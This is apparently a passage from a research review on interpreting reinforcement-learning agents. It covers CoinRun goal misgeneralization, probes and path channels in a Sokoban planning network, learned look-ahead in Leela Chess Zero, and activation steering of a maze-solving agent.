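This is a serious problem for finding a wrong goal by attributing the value function. Only the actor chooses the moves, so even a perfect explanation of the value estimate could have led a developer to the wrong diagnosis. The same method also works on the actor's outputs, where it can, for example, divide up the score for pressing right. That would at least explain the part of the network that chooses the moves, although the reasons for one move don't necessarily reveal the agent's goal.

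*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives more evidence on what the agent had learned. The aim was for a CoinRun agent to ask an expert for help when it saw a misplaced coin. The paper trained two helper policies on levels with moved coins to decide, at each step, whether the agent or the expert would choose the move. One helper saw the game's image and asked for help 11.4 per cent of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. The other saw only the activations in the agent's next-to-last layer. It asked 6.1 per cent of the time with a coin and 13.4 per cent without one, and tended to ask near ledges.

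If those activations had contained the coin's position, the second helper could presumably have learned to use it. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. Their evidence is indirect, since a helper can fail to use information that is there. It also concerns only one layer near the end of the network, whereas Hilton and colleagues found their coin feature much earlier, in a different agent. A network might detect coins in an early layer and lose the information later because nothing in training required it. That would explain how an agent could have a coin feature and still ignore coins.

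### Why the coin feature was weak evidence

Hilton and colleagues' own article contains an example that helps to explain the missed fault, although they used it to explain why some attributions had unexpected signs. A coin and a long wall appear together at the end of every training level. Suppose that the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or it could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. It could also ignore the coin and add 2 for the wall. If $c$ and $w$ are the points it adds for the coin and the wall, training requires only that

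$$c + w = 2$$

Every solution fits the training levels equally well, so the reward can't determine how the network divides the value between them. The division depends on which solution the training algorithm and the network's structure happen to produce.

If the network only added a number for each object, attribution would reveal its choice. But it might also respond to combinations of objects. Suppose it adds 2 points only when a coin and a wall appear together, by multiplying a coin activation by a wall activation. Integrated gradients splits the credit for this product equally between the two, so the coin gets 1 point even though a coin by itself adds nothing.

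| What the network adds to the value | Coin's attribution when both are visible | What a coin alone adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a coin, 1 for a wall | +1 | +1 |
| 3 for a coin, −1 for a wall | +3 | +3 |
| 0 for a coin, 2 for a wall | 0 | 0 |
| 2 for a coin and a wall together | +1 | 0 |

On ordinary levels, the coin has the same attribution in the first and last rows. Nobody has shown that the CoinRun network works like the last row, but some evidence fits. The coin generally lost its positive attribution when it was away from the wall, and the background shape that the network mistook for a coin was next to a wall.

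To settle the question, a developer needs images in which the coin and the wall are apart, but anyone who has built such levels can simply run the agent on them and see what it does. Attribution may still help earlier, when the developer is choosing what to separate in the next set of test levels. It lists the features that affect the value estimate, which could include some that nobody had thought of.

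### Saliency maps as untested hypotheses

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that researchers often draw conclusions like this without testing them. In 11 of the 90 papers they reviewed, they found 46 claims about reinforcement-learning agents that relied on saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experimental evidence.

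They recommend restating each claim in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. They then change the state of the game, for example by moving an object, in a way that should leave the pattern intact if the claim is true. Most saliency methods blur or mask pixels instead, which produces pictures that the game could never show, so the network's response to them may not mean much.

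Atrey and colleagues tested three claims on two Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A popular claim is that agents learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim at it, and the saliency maps highlighted the tunnel. If they highlighted it because the agent aims at tunnels, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. The highlight weakened when they shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right, so it depended at least partly on location.

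In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the score displayed on the screen was often as salient as the player's character. The agent may have been using the score to keep track of its route. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways, such as fixing it or replacing it with random numbers. The agent did worse in every case, typically because it died earlier, but the saliency of the score followed almost the same pattern as before. So the agent did depend on the displayed score, but the saliency maps were of little use for predicting how much each change would harm its play.

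Measurements over 1,000 frames of Amidar showed no substantial relationship between an enemy's saliency and its distance from the player, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect. People watching the saliency maps had also thought that enemies were more salient near the player, because they expected this of an agent that had learned to watch for enemies.

Three claims about two agents are too few to show how often such explanations are wrong. But the CoinRun case closely fits the same form of explanation: the coin is salient, so the agent has learned to recognise coins and therefore goes to them. Moving the coin tests that explanation, and the agent doesn't go to it. Hilton and colleagues did better than most by this standard, because they tested two of their features with edits.

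Researchers still use saliency maps on reinforcement-learning agents mainly for exploration, according to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which cites only two earlier studies that moved towards quantitative and systematic analysis. Newer work on CoinRun has the same limitation. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) applied two attribution methods to five kinds of CoinRun agent at five points in training. The maps covered 37.6 per cent of the picture for an agent with a built-in reward for curiosity and 28.1 per cent for the agent with the narrowest coverage. Pandev didn't move the coin or change the agents' activations, so the study compares the maps without testing what the agents respond to. The agents also played only ten levels, and Hilton and colleagues had found features much harder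 to interpret in an agent trained on 100 levels than in one trained on many more.

Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, come closer to meeting the objection. They argue that attribution and probing provide only correlational insights, so they change the network to make its weights easier to analyse. An ordinary convolutional layer applies a filter and then sets negative results to zero. Theirs applies two filters and multiplies the results. For any combination of output channels, the response to a patch $p$ of the layer's input is then

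$$p^{\top} Q\, p = \sum_i \lambda_i (f_i \cdot p)^2$$

The matrix $Q$, the filters $f_i$ and their strengths $\lambda_i$ come from the weights. The equation holds for every input, including pictures that never appeared in training, whereas an attribution applies only to the picture it was computed for.

Oozeer and colleagues tried this on a maze game in which a mouse looks for cheese. They trained a probe to distinguish 2,000 mazes with cheese in a particular square from 2,000 mazes without cheese, then used the equation to find the filters that contributed most to the probe's output. One filter responded most strongly where the cheese was but also responded to other patterns, and another filter reduced the response to those patterns.

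They also removed filters to see which ones the agent needed. On 20 test mazes, the agent performed as well as before with only two filters left for each output channel of the last convolutional layer. It could still solve mazes without any contribution from that layer, though it took more steps on average. To show that the cheese filters make the mouse go to the cheese, one would have to alter those filters in particular and see whether the mouse went somewhere else. The method also requires training the agent with the modified layers, so it can't diagnose an ordinary network like the one Hilton and colleagues published.

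## Locating plans and concepts inside agents that play Sokoban and chess

Researchers who look for plans inside agents that play Sokoban consider it essential to change a representation they find and check whether the agent behaves differently. Hilton and colleagues did not run this test on the coin feature they found in the CoinRun network. The Sokoban researchers have also traced much of how one network's weights build a plan, so Sokoban is a good case for seeing what a developer could do with a fairly detailed account of the mechanism.

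### Sokoban and the DRC(3,3) network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and a playing area of 8×8 squares. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained an agent that earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for each box it put on a target, and lost 0.1 points for every step.

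The agent's network is a DRC(3,3), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Unlike the CoinRun agent, it has a memory because it carries activations from one step to the next. It has three convolutional layers with 32 channels each, and it runs all three layers three times before every move. Each channel matches the level square for square, apart from small offsets, which makes the activations much easier to relate to the game.

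Nobody programmed this network to plan, and it has no built-in simulator of the game. Yet its success rate rises by 4.7 percentage points if it has to wait six steps, called thinking steps, before its first move. The improvement suggests that the network is planning, but it doesn't show what it computes while it waits.

### What counts as finding a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and they set two conditions for saying that a network represents one. Let $z_t$ be the network's activations now, $s_k$ a situation later in the level, and $a_k$ the action the agent takes there. A simple probe $m$ has to satisfy

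$$a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k) \quad \text{on average, for } k > t$$

This must hold both while the agent plays normally and after someone alters $z_t$. If the alteration changes the probe's reading from "up" to "left", the agent should later go left. Without the requirement about altering $z_t$, a probe could pass by picking up information that the network holds but never uses.

A linear probe multiplies the activations $h$ by a set of weights $p$ and adds up the results, which gives a reading $h \cdot p$. The smallest change to the activations that raises the reading to a chosen level $\alpha$ is

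$$h' = h + p\,\frac{\max(0,\; \alpha - h \cdot p)}{\lVert p \rVert^2}$$

Suppose $h = (2, 1)$ and $p = (1, 2)$, so the reading is $2 + 2 = 4$, and the researcher wants it to be 14. The gap is 10 and $\lVert p \rVert^2$ is 5, so the formula adds $p$ twice, which gives new activations of $(4, 5)$ and a reading of $4 + 10 = 14$. If the reading had already been 14 or more, the formula would have changed nothing. A cruder method always adds $p$ once, which would raise the reading only to 9 here and would overshoot in other cases.

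A small change makes the test more informative, because a large one can alter behaviour just by disrupting the network. Taufeeque and colleagues found that high values of $\alpha$ could make the agent move at random and low values could have no effect, so they searched for the value that worked best for each probe.

### Redirecting the agent along another route

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC(3,3) agent and probed it for two concepts at every square. One is whether the agent will step onto the square later in the level, and from which direction. The other is whether it will push a box off the square, and in which direction. Each concept has five values, the four directions and "never". Each probe takes as input only one layer's 32 activations at that square, so it has 160 weights.

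A probe this small has little capacity to solve the level itself. To check this, Bush and colleagues trained similar probes on the agent's raw observation of the level, and these did far worse. They scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of actual cases it identifies. Plain accuracy would have been misleading because the agent never touches most squares, so a probe could score well by always predicting "never".

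The probes' readings, drawn as arrows on the grid, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at a time. In one level, the arrows first showed a box going down a corridor to the nearest target, a route that would have blocked the agent's way to another box. Over the next few rounds of computation, the arrows changed to a longer route that left the corridor open.

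The arrows can also explain a failure. Bush and colleagues built levels where the agent starts beside a box and a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target blocks the corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when corridors were 2 squares long, but three when they were 14 squares long. During the thinking steps, the planned route extended backward from the far end of the corridor. Until it reached the mouth, nothing in the plan conflicted with pushing the near box onto the near target.

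So the agent could solve these levels but started moving too soon, which a developer could correct by making it wait. Testing the agent with different waiting times would have led to the same fix without probes. The probes show why waiting helps, which also lets a developer predict that longer corridors will need longer waits.

For the causal test, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They added the probe's "never" direction to squares on the short route and the appropriate movement direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Interventions in the last layer succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time for walking routes and 80.6 per cent for box routes, compared with 27.8 and 4.1 per cent for random changes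 of similar size.

The random changes to walking routes had very uneven results, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, so disturbing the right squares can sometimes redirect the agent even when the direction of the change is meaningless. The box result is clearer evidence. The levels in both sets had two working routes, so the experiment shows that a developer can choose between workable plans. Bush and colleagues also tried to steer the agent to a solution in levels it normally fails, which is closer to correcting it, and they report that the results support the same conclusion.

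### A concept that is easy to read and hardly affects behaviour

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a tougher test in 2024. They used standard hard levels instead of handcrafted ones and made about 24,000 interventions, each aimed at changing a particular move. They also probed for which box the agent would push next and which target it would fill next.

| What the probe predicts | F1 (%) | Interventions that changed behaviour as intended (%) | Best case (%) |
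|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box's next push | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent's next move | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The best-case column counts a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. Taufeeque and colleagues included it because the agent seemed to resist changes that would obviously trap a box, such as pushing it against a wall it would later have to leave. That may be true, but the column is weak evidence for it, because three independent tries would produce figures close to those in the table. If each try had a 49.3 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed 87 per cent of the time. If each had a 7.1 per cent chance, at least one would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

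The probe for the agent's next move predicts it fairly well, but editing the representation the probe detects changes the move only about once in 14 tries. A developer who looked only at the F1 score would have tried to correct the agent by editing something with little influence on it. The probe for the next box shows the same gap between prediction and influence.

Bush and colleagues had found the opposite ranking, with the agent's own path easier to redirect than a box's. Differences between the tests could explain this. In Bush and colleagues' walking levels, the agent had to cross the grid before it reached any boxes, and they changed several squares and kept renewing the changes. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the square that the agent or box currently occupied, in levels where many moves are pushes. While the agent is pushing a box, the plan for the box largely determines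 where the agent goes. If this explanation is right, the concept of the agent's own path does drive behaviour, but only in some situations, and a developer would need to know which ones.

When the researchers stopped forcing a bad plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed that instead. The same tendency could hinder a developer who wants to remove a bad plan, since the network might rebuild that plan as soon as the intervention stops. A lasting correction would probably have to change the weights that produce the plan.

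Reading the agent's plan is useful even if developers don't change it. The box probe predicted over 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps ahead, so a developer could use it to detect an irreversible push and stop the agent before it happens.

Locating an agent's plan can also keep a developer from correcting something that isn't a fault. The Sokoban agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which looks like a mistake because it loses 0.1 points per step. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan was worse than usual when a circle began, with an F1 of 51 compared with 68 at other times, and that it improved about 60 per cent faster during the circle. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. Most of the circling therefore seems to give the network time to finish its plan, and training the agent not to circle could make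 it worse at solving levels.

### How the weights build a plan

Probes show that a plan exists but not how the network produces it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for this process in the channels and weights of the 2024 network. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that many store future moves directly. For example, one channel is strongly active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

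The researchers classify 59 of the 96 channels as path channels: 20 for box moves, 10 for the agent's moves and 29 that combine several directions. Of the other 37, eight mark objects such as targets, and eight pick out the next move. The researchers left the remaining 21 unlabeled because they found no clear pattern in them.

To test this classification, they erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current picture. The channels could still respond to the level but could no longer store a plan.

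| Channels erased | Fall in solve rate (%) |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6 |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3 |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5 |

The middle row compares equal numbers of channels, because erasing 59 might do more damage than erasing 37 simply by removing more of them. Erasing the path channels still does about four times as much damage as erasing the others. The 10.5 per cent loss shows that the other channels also contribute, so a developer can't ignore them.

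Taufeeque and colleagues also changed the channels' activations to make the agent take a different action. This worked 86.3 per cent of the time with the box channels and 53.2 per cent with the agent channels, compared with best-case scores of 82.5 and 20.7 per cent for the earlier probes. The improvement was small for boxes but large for the agent's moves. They argue that the probes had also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. The agent channels scored lower than the box channels because the test included steps on which the agent was pushing a box.

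The highest intervention score, 99.7 per cent, came from four channels that pass the next move to the output. Changing them controls the agent almost perfectly one step at a time, but they come after the plan, so a developer who chose where to edit by score alone would not correct the reason for a bad move.

The path channels made it possible to interpret the weights between them. The network builds a plan in roughly four stages:

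1. It activates path channels on squares next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Small filters, which the paper calls plan-extension kernels, lengthen each route by one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a route and weaken it. The paper calls this pruning.
4. Where two routes would push a box in different directions from the same square, the more active direction suppresses the other. This is the winner-takes-all mechanism.

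A simplified version of the rule for a "push right" channel $R$ shows how one set of weights can do most of this. Let $x$ increase to the right and $y$ increase downwards, and let $D$ be the "push down" channel:

$$R_{\text{new}}(x,y) = R(x,y) + f\,R(x-1,y) + b\,R(x+1,y) + t\,D(x,y-1) - c\,D(x,y) - O(x,y)$$

The weights $f$, $b$, $t$ and $c$ are positive, and $O$ is large at obstacles. The $f$ term extends a route forward, because if the agent pushes a box right from the square on the left, the box arrives here and can keep going. The $b$ term extends a route backward from a target. The $t$ term lets a box that arrives from above turn right. Because $t$ is smaller than $f$, routes tend to stay straight. The $c$ term makes the directions compete. The real network has several channels for each direction, and it limits and gates their activations, so its behaviour is much less tidy.

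The rule also produces pruning. If a route runs into a wall, $O$ makes $R$ negative there, and the $b$ term carries the negative value back along the route, one square at a time, until another route becomes stronger. In one large level, the researchers made the negative values at a wall positive, and the network's planned route then went straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same kind of change prevented pruning in 85.1 per cent of cases for channels that store moves more than about ten steps ahead. The figure was 48.9 per cent for channels that store nearer moves, perhaps because negative values in those channels also come from the competition between directions.

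The agent loses points for every step and usually takes short routes, but the path channels don't appear to store a route's length. Instead, all routes grow at about the same speed, so the short ones connect first. This implies that the agent won't favor the shorter of two routes that are equally close to connecting, which people would be unlikely to predict from watching it. When the researchers gave the network two partly built routes, 13 and 7 squares long and each two squares short of the target, it chose the longer one.

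This mistake resembles the CoinRun fault on a small scale, except that the researchers found it by studying the network's mechanism before they saw it cause a failure. They had to write the unfinished routes into the network's memory to produce it, so it may never matter in ordinary play.

A developer who knows the relevant weights can edit them permanently. The researchers strengthened the extension kernels to help the agent with larger levels, and the 2024 study had replaced the network's output head with probes for a similar purpose. The account also seems to hold for retrained copies. Four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points, developed path channels and extension kernels, and most showed a clear winner-takes-all pattern. An automatic method, which agreed only moderately well with labels made by hand, found 28 to 36 planning channels in each,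 compared with 38 in the original. The channels are numbered differently in each copy, so a developer would have to locate them again after retraining.

The 2025 study did not test its account on other kinds of network, and the account does not fully explain this network's behaviour. The researchers can't predict when the agent will switch from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, sometimes changes its plan for no apparent reason and without improving it. A developer would most want to correct faults like these. The agent also fails 57 per cent of the hard levels, and the account explains these failures much less well than it explains how the agent builds a plan.

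### Whether the network searches among plans

Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent searches. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them influence its actions, and they take the abandoned routes in their arrow maps as signs of evaluation. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues set a stricter standard for search, which required the network to produce several plans, estimate how good each would be and select the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't do this. They found no plan values when they probed for them, and the thinking time a level needed did not track the work that A*, a standard search algorithm, would do on it.

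The 2025 paper moves closer to Bush and colleagues' position. It shows two complete routes active at once until one suppresses the other, and it likens the strength of a route's activations to an estimate of value. On that basis, it claims that the network is a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained network that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. Much of the disagreement is about definitions. The later findings would satisfy a loose definition of search, but they satisfy the strict one only if activation strength counts as an estimate of how good a plan is.

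How the network chooses a route affects what a developer could edit. If it scored finished plans, the developer could look for the score and change what raises it. If routes compete as they grow, there may be no separate score, and the developer would have to change the weights that start, extend and suppress routes. Calling the network a mesa-optimizer doesn't settle whether someone could replace a wrong goal, because this agent's goal, getting boxes onto targets, is the one it was rewarded for.

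### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network as it chose moves without the search program. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters, about 80 times as many as the Sokoban network. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads move information between squares.

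The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't. They looked for signs of the third move in each solution, the player's next move after the opponent's reply. Their main method, activation patching, compares a run of the network on the original position with a run on a slightly changed position that has a different best move. The researchers copy the activations for one square in one layer from the second run into the first and measure how much the probability of the right move falls.

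Patching layer 10 at the square where the third move would end reduced the log odds of the right first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential of the squares with no obvious role in the puzzle reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55. A probe could identify where the third move would end with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

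One attention head often carried information from the third move's square to the first move's. The researchers set that single connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero. This lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in more than 10 per cent of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together.

A developer could use these results to check whether the network considered the right continuation before it chose a move. But Jenner and colleagues included only puzzles the network solved, so their results don't explain its mistakes. They also followed one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended the work to a version of the network that takes only the current position as input, which makes altered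 positions easier to create.

### Right answers that the chess network discards

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined the network's mistakes by working out which move it would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, stopping at an earlier layer would have given the right move, but the final output was wrong. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles using nearly the same criteria as Jenner and colleagues, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

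One of the 15 layers might sometimes favour the right move by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching, attention and probe experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The results followed the same pattern as on solved puzzles, though the causal effects were somewhat smaller. Apparently the look-ahead was still working, but something later in the network overrode it.

The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3 per cent. Its later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers steered the activations against that preference, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

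This is one of the clearest cases of an internal analysis improving a diagnosis. The analysis suggests leaving the network's look-ahead alone and working on the last layers, whereas someone who saw only the moves might conclude that the network can't look far enough ahead and train it on deeper tactics. In 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the right move was still ahead after the final attention stage, so the override seems to happen mostly in the processing step after it.

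The steering may not be a good correction, because the 71.7 per cent comes from positions where caution was a mistake, and caution is often right in chess. Using the answer from an earlier layer would be worse. In a tournament between the layers, the full network was rated 2,268, and the version that stopped one layer earlier was rated 1,670.

A simpler remedy may be to have the program try out moves and compare the network's estimates of the chance of winning, which come from a separate output. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, this output gave a higher estimate for the position after the right move than for the position after the move the network chose. Leela's search program already makes such comparisons in a more elaborate way. This remedy requires more computation for each move but no knowledge of the network's layers.

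### Concepts that nobody had named

All the probes above needed someone to choose a concept first. Bush and colleagues correctly guessed that the Sokoban network would store directions square by square. But a fault could easily depend on a concept nobody has thought of, as the coin fault might have if the wall had been less noticeable.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They chose positions to illustrate each concept. Four top grandmasters studied these positions and got better at solving them. This suggests that the concepts are meaningful and that experts can learn them even when they have no familiar names.

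The method could suggest causes of a fault that a developer would not think to probe for. But the grandmasters' improvement is evidence of what people can learn from the concepts, not of whether changing those concepts would change the program's moves.

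## Changing behaviour by editing what has been located

If researchers change a representation and the agent's behaviour changes as they predicted, they have good evidence that the network uses that representation, but they have not necessarily corrected a fault. An edit that removes an ability usually makes the agent worse. An edit that redirects the agent corrects a fault only if it moves the agent towards the intended goal. An edit that improves the agent's play may correct a fault, or it may instead usefully extend the agent to situations it was never built for.

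Edits also differ in how long they last. A change to the weights affects every level the agent plays from then on. A change to the activations affects only the current step, unless the network has a memory that carries the change forward. Without memory, someone has to keep applying the change. With or without memory, an activation change often has to be worked out again for each new level.

### Removing an ability from the CoinRun agent

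Hilton and colleagues wanted a quantitative check on what they had learned from feature attribution. They made one edit to blind their CoinRun agent to buzzsaws and a separate one to blind it to enemies moving left. Each feature corresponds to a direction $v$ in the space of the layer's 32 channels, and this matrix removes it:

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves activations as they are, and the second term picks out the part of the activations that lies along $v$. Suppose the layer has only two channels, $v = (2, 1)$, and the activations at some position are $a = (3, 4)$. Then $v \cdot a = 10$ and $\lVert v \rVert^2 = 5$, so the matrix subtracts $v$ twice:

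$$Pa = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & -0.4 \\ -0.4 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

If a buzzsaw appears and adds $5v$, the activations become $(13, 9)$, and $P$ again turns them into $(-1, 2)$. The next layer therefore receives the same numbers whether the buzzsaw is there or not.

The example also shows how this edit can do unwanted damage. It changes activations of $(0, 5)$ to $(-2, 4)$, disturbing anything else the network encodes in the second channel. Hilton and colleagues largely avoided this because each of their features was close to a single channel. With $v = (1, 0)$, the matrix sets the first channel to zero and leaves the second unchanged.

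They built the edit into the network by multiplying the next layer's weights by $P$, which has the same effect as multiplying the activations by $P$. They had designed the network without layer-skipping connections, so information about buzzsaws could not bypass the edited layer. They then ran each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it hit when it failed.

| Agent | Buzzsaw (% of levels) | Enemy moving left (%) | Enemy moving right (%) | Several causes or other (%) |
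|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The buzzsaw edit made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common and hardly changed the other failure rates. But an agent that can't see buzzsaws fails because of them on 32.20 per cent of levels (last row), and the edit raised the rate only 39 per cent of the way from the original figure to that one. When Hilton and colleagues tried repeating the procedure, they could not get beyond about 50 per cent without harming the agent's other abilities. They concluded that the network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. A developer who tried to remove a fault this way might also make it rarer without eliminating it.

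The other edit may have affected more than its target. Failures caused by enemies moving right rose from 12 levels to 97, which is much too large a difference to be chance. Hilton and colleagues reported no statistically measurable effect on the agent's other abilities, and they pointed out that enemies can change direction. An enemy might have been moving left when the agent needed to react, then turned before they collided. In that case the edit worked as intended, and the failure was counted under enemies moving right only because of the turn. But the feature might also help the network detect enemies moving right, in which case the edit removed more than intended. Replays of the 97 failures would help settle this by showing which way each enemy was moving just before the collision.

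Deleting part of a network can also test an account of how it makes decisions. Taufeeque and colleagues deleted the weights through which the "push down" and "push right" channels of their Sokoban network suppress each other. In a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active, whereas the unedited network quickly settled on one. This supports their account of how the network chooses between routes, but the edit removed a mechanism the agent needs.

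Removing part of a network could correct a fault if the network has separate computations for the wanted and unwanted behaviour, because the wanted behaviour would take over once the unwanted one was gone. This probably wouldn't work for the CoinRun agent, since there is no sign that it would start going to coins if a developer removed its ability to detect the end wall. An agent that already pursues the intended goal some of the time is a better candidate.

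### Redirecting the maze agent

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent of this kind in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Langosco and colleagues had trained it to find cheese that was always somewhere in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right of a maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent goes to it in some mazes and heads for the top right in others.

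Mini and colleagues first studied the agent's behaviour in 5,239 mazes where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner split at some point, the "decision square". The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. A simple statistical model correctly predicted the outcome 82.4 per cent of the time from three distances: from the cheese to the corner in a straight line, and from the decision square to the cheese both in a straight line and in steps. The agent was more likely to go to nearby cheese. Straight-line distance seemed to matter even when the number of steps was the same, although only the number of steps affects how soon the agent gets its reward. Mini and colleagues took this as evidence that the agent has more than one goal and that the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues. A developer could use these results to predict where the agent will go wrong without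 looking inside the network.

They then found that 11 of the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the network seemed to track the cheese. To test this, they replaced these channels' activations with those from a different maze. If the channels hold only the position of the cheese, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 11 per cent of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40 per cent when it was somewhere else. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly through the position of the cheese, but they also carry some other information.

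#### The cheese vector

To change how strongly the agent pursues cheese, Mini and colleagues calculated a "cheese vector" for each maze. They recorded the layer's activations with the agent at its starting square, once with the cheese in place and once without it, and took the difference. During play, they added a multiple of this vector to the activations at every step:

$$A' = A + \alpha\,\left(A_{\text{cheese}} - A_{\text{no cheese}}\right)$$

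With $\alpha = -1$, the edit subtracts the vector. At the starting square, $A$ equals $A_{\text{cheese}}$, so the result is exactly $A_{\text{no cheese}}$, and the agent must behave as if the cheese were absent. The real test comes after the agent has moved. The same vector often still worked then, though in a few mazes the edited agent behaved differently from one in a maze without cheese.

A cheese vector from one maze also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of where it had been in the first maze. The vector therefore seems to represent cheese at a particular place, not a general interest in cheese. A developer couldn't build one vector into the network and expect it to work wherever the cheese was.

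Mini and colleagues made a similar vector for the corner. They altered each maze so that the agent could get closer to the extreme top right, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. They tested both vectors in 100 mazes by measuring how likely the agent was, at the decision square, to take the route to the cheese or the route to the corner.

| Edit | Effect on the agent's choice | What the intended effect would do to the fault |
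|---|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Much less likely to go to the cheese | Make it worse |
| Add the top-right vector | Much more likely to go to the corner | Make it worse |
| Add the cheese vector | No effect | Correct it |
| Subtract the top-right vector | No effect | Correct it |

Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector both changed the agent's behaviour, but each made the fault worse. The two edits that would have corrected it, by making the agent seek the cheese more or the corner less, did nothing. Mini and colleagues tried other values of $\alpha$, but these made no appreciable difference. Applying the two working edits together produced both effects, so the method can combine changes.

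One possible explanation is that the cheese signal has already reached its maximum effect. Adding the cheese vector at the starting square doubles the cheese's contribution to the activations. If later layers respond only to whether cheese is present, doubling the signal would change nothing, even though removing it would matter a great deal. The agent would then be detecting the cheese but ignoring it, because something later in the network gives more weight to the corner. Nobody has shown that this happens. If it does, a developer would have to edit the part of the network that weighs the two goals against each other, rather than the 11 channels.

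#### Moving the target

Mini and colleagues also tried to send the agent to a target square they chose, by setting one activation to 5.5 at the corresponding position in a cheese-tracking channel. Changing this one activation, out of 32,768 in the layer, was often enough to make the agent go to the target and ignore the real cheese. In other cases the agent ignored the target, just as it sometimes ignores cheese.

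To measure this, they removed the cheese, tried every square of the maze as a target, and calculated how strongly the edited agent favoured the direct route:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

The route has $t$ steps, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the agent makes the right move at step $i$. Taking the $t$-th root gives a kind of average probability per step, so long routes don't score lower just for being long. In 13×13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695.

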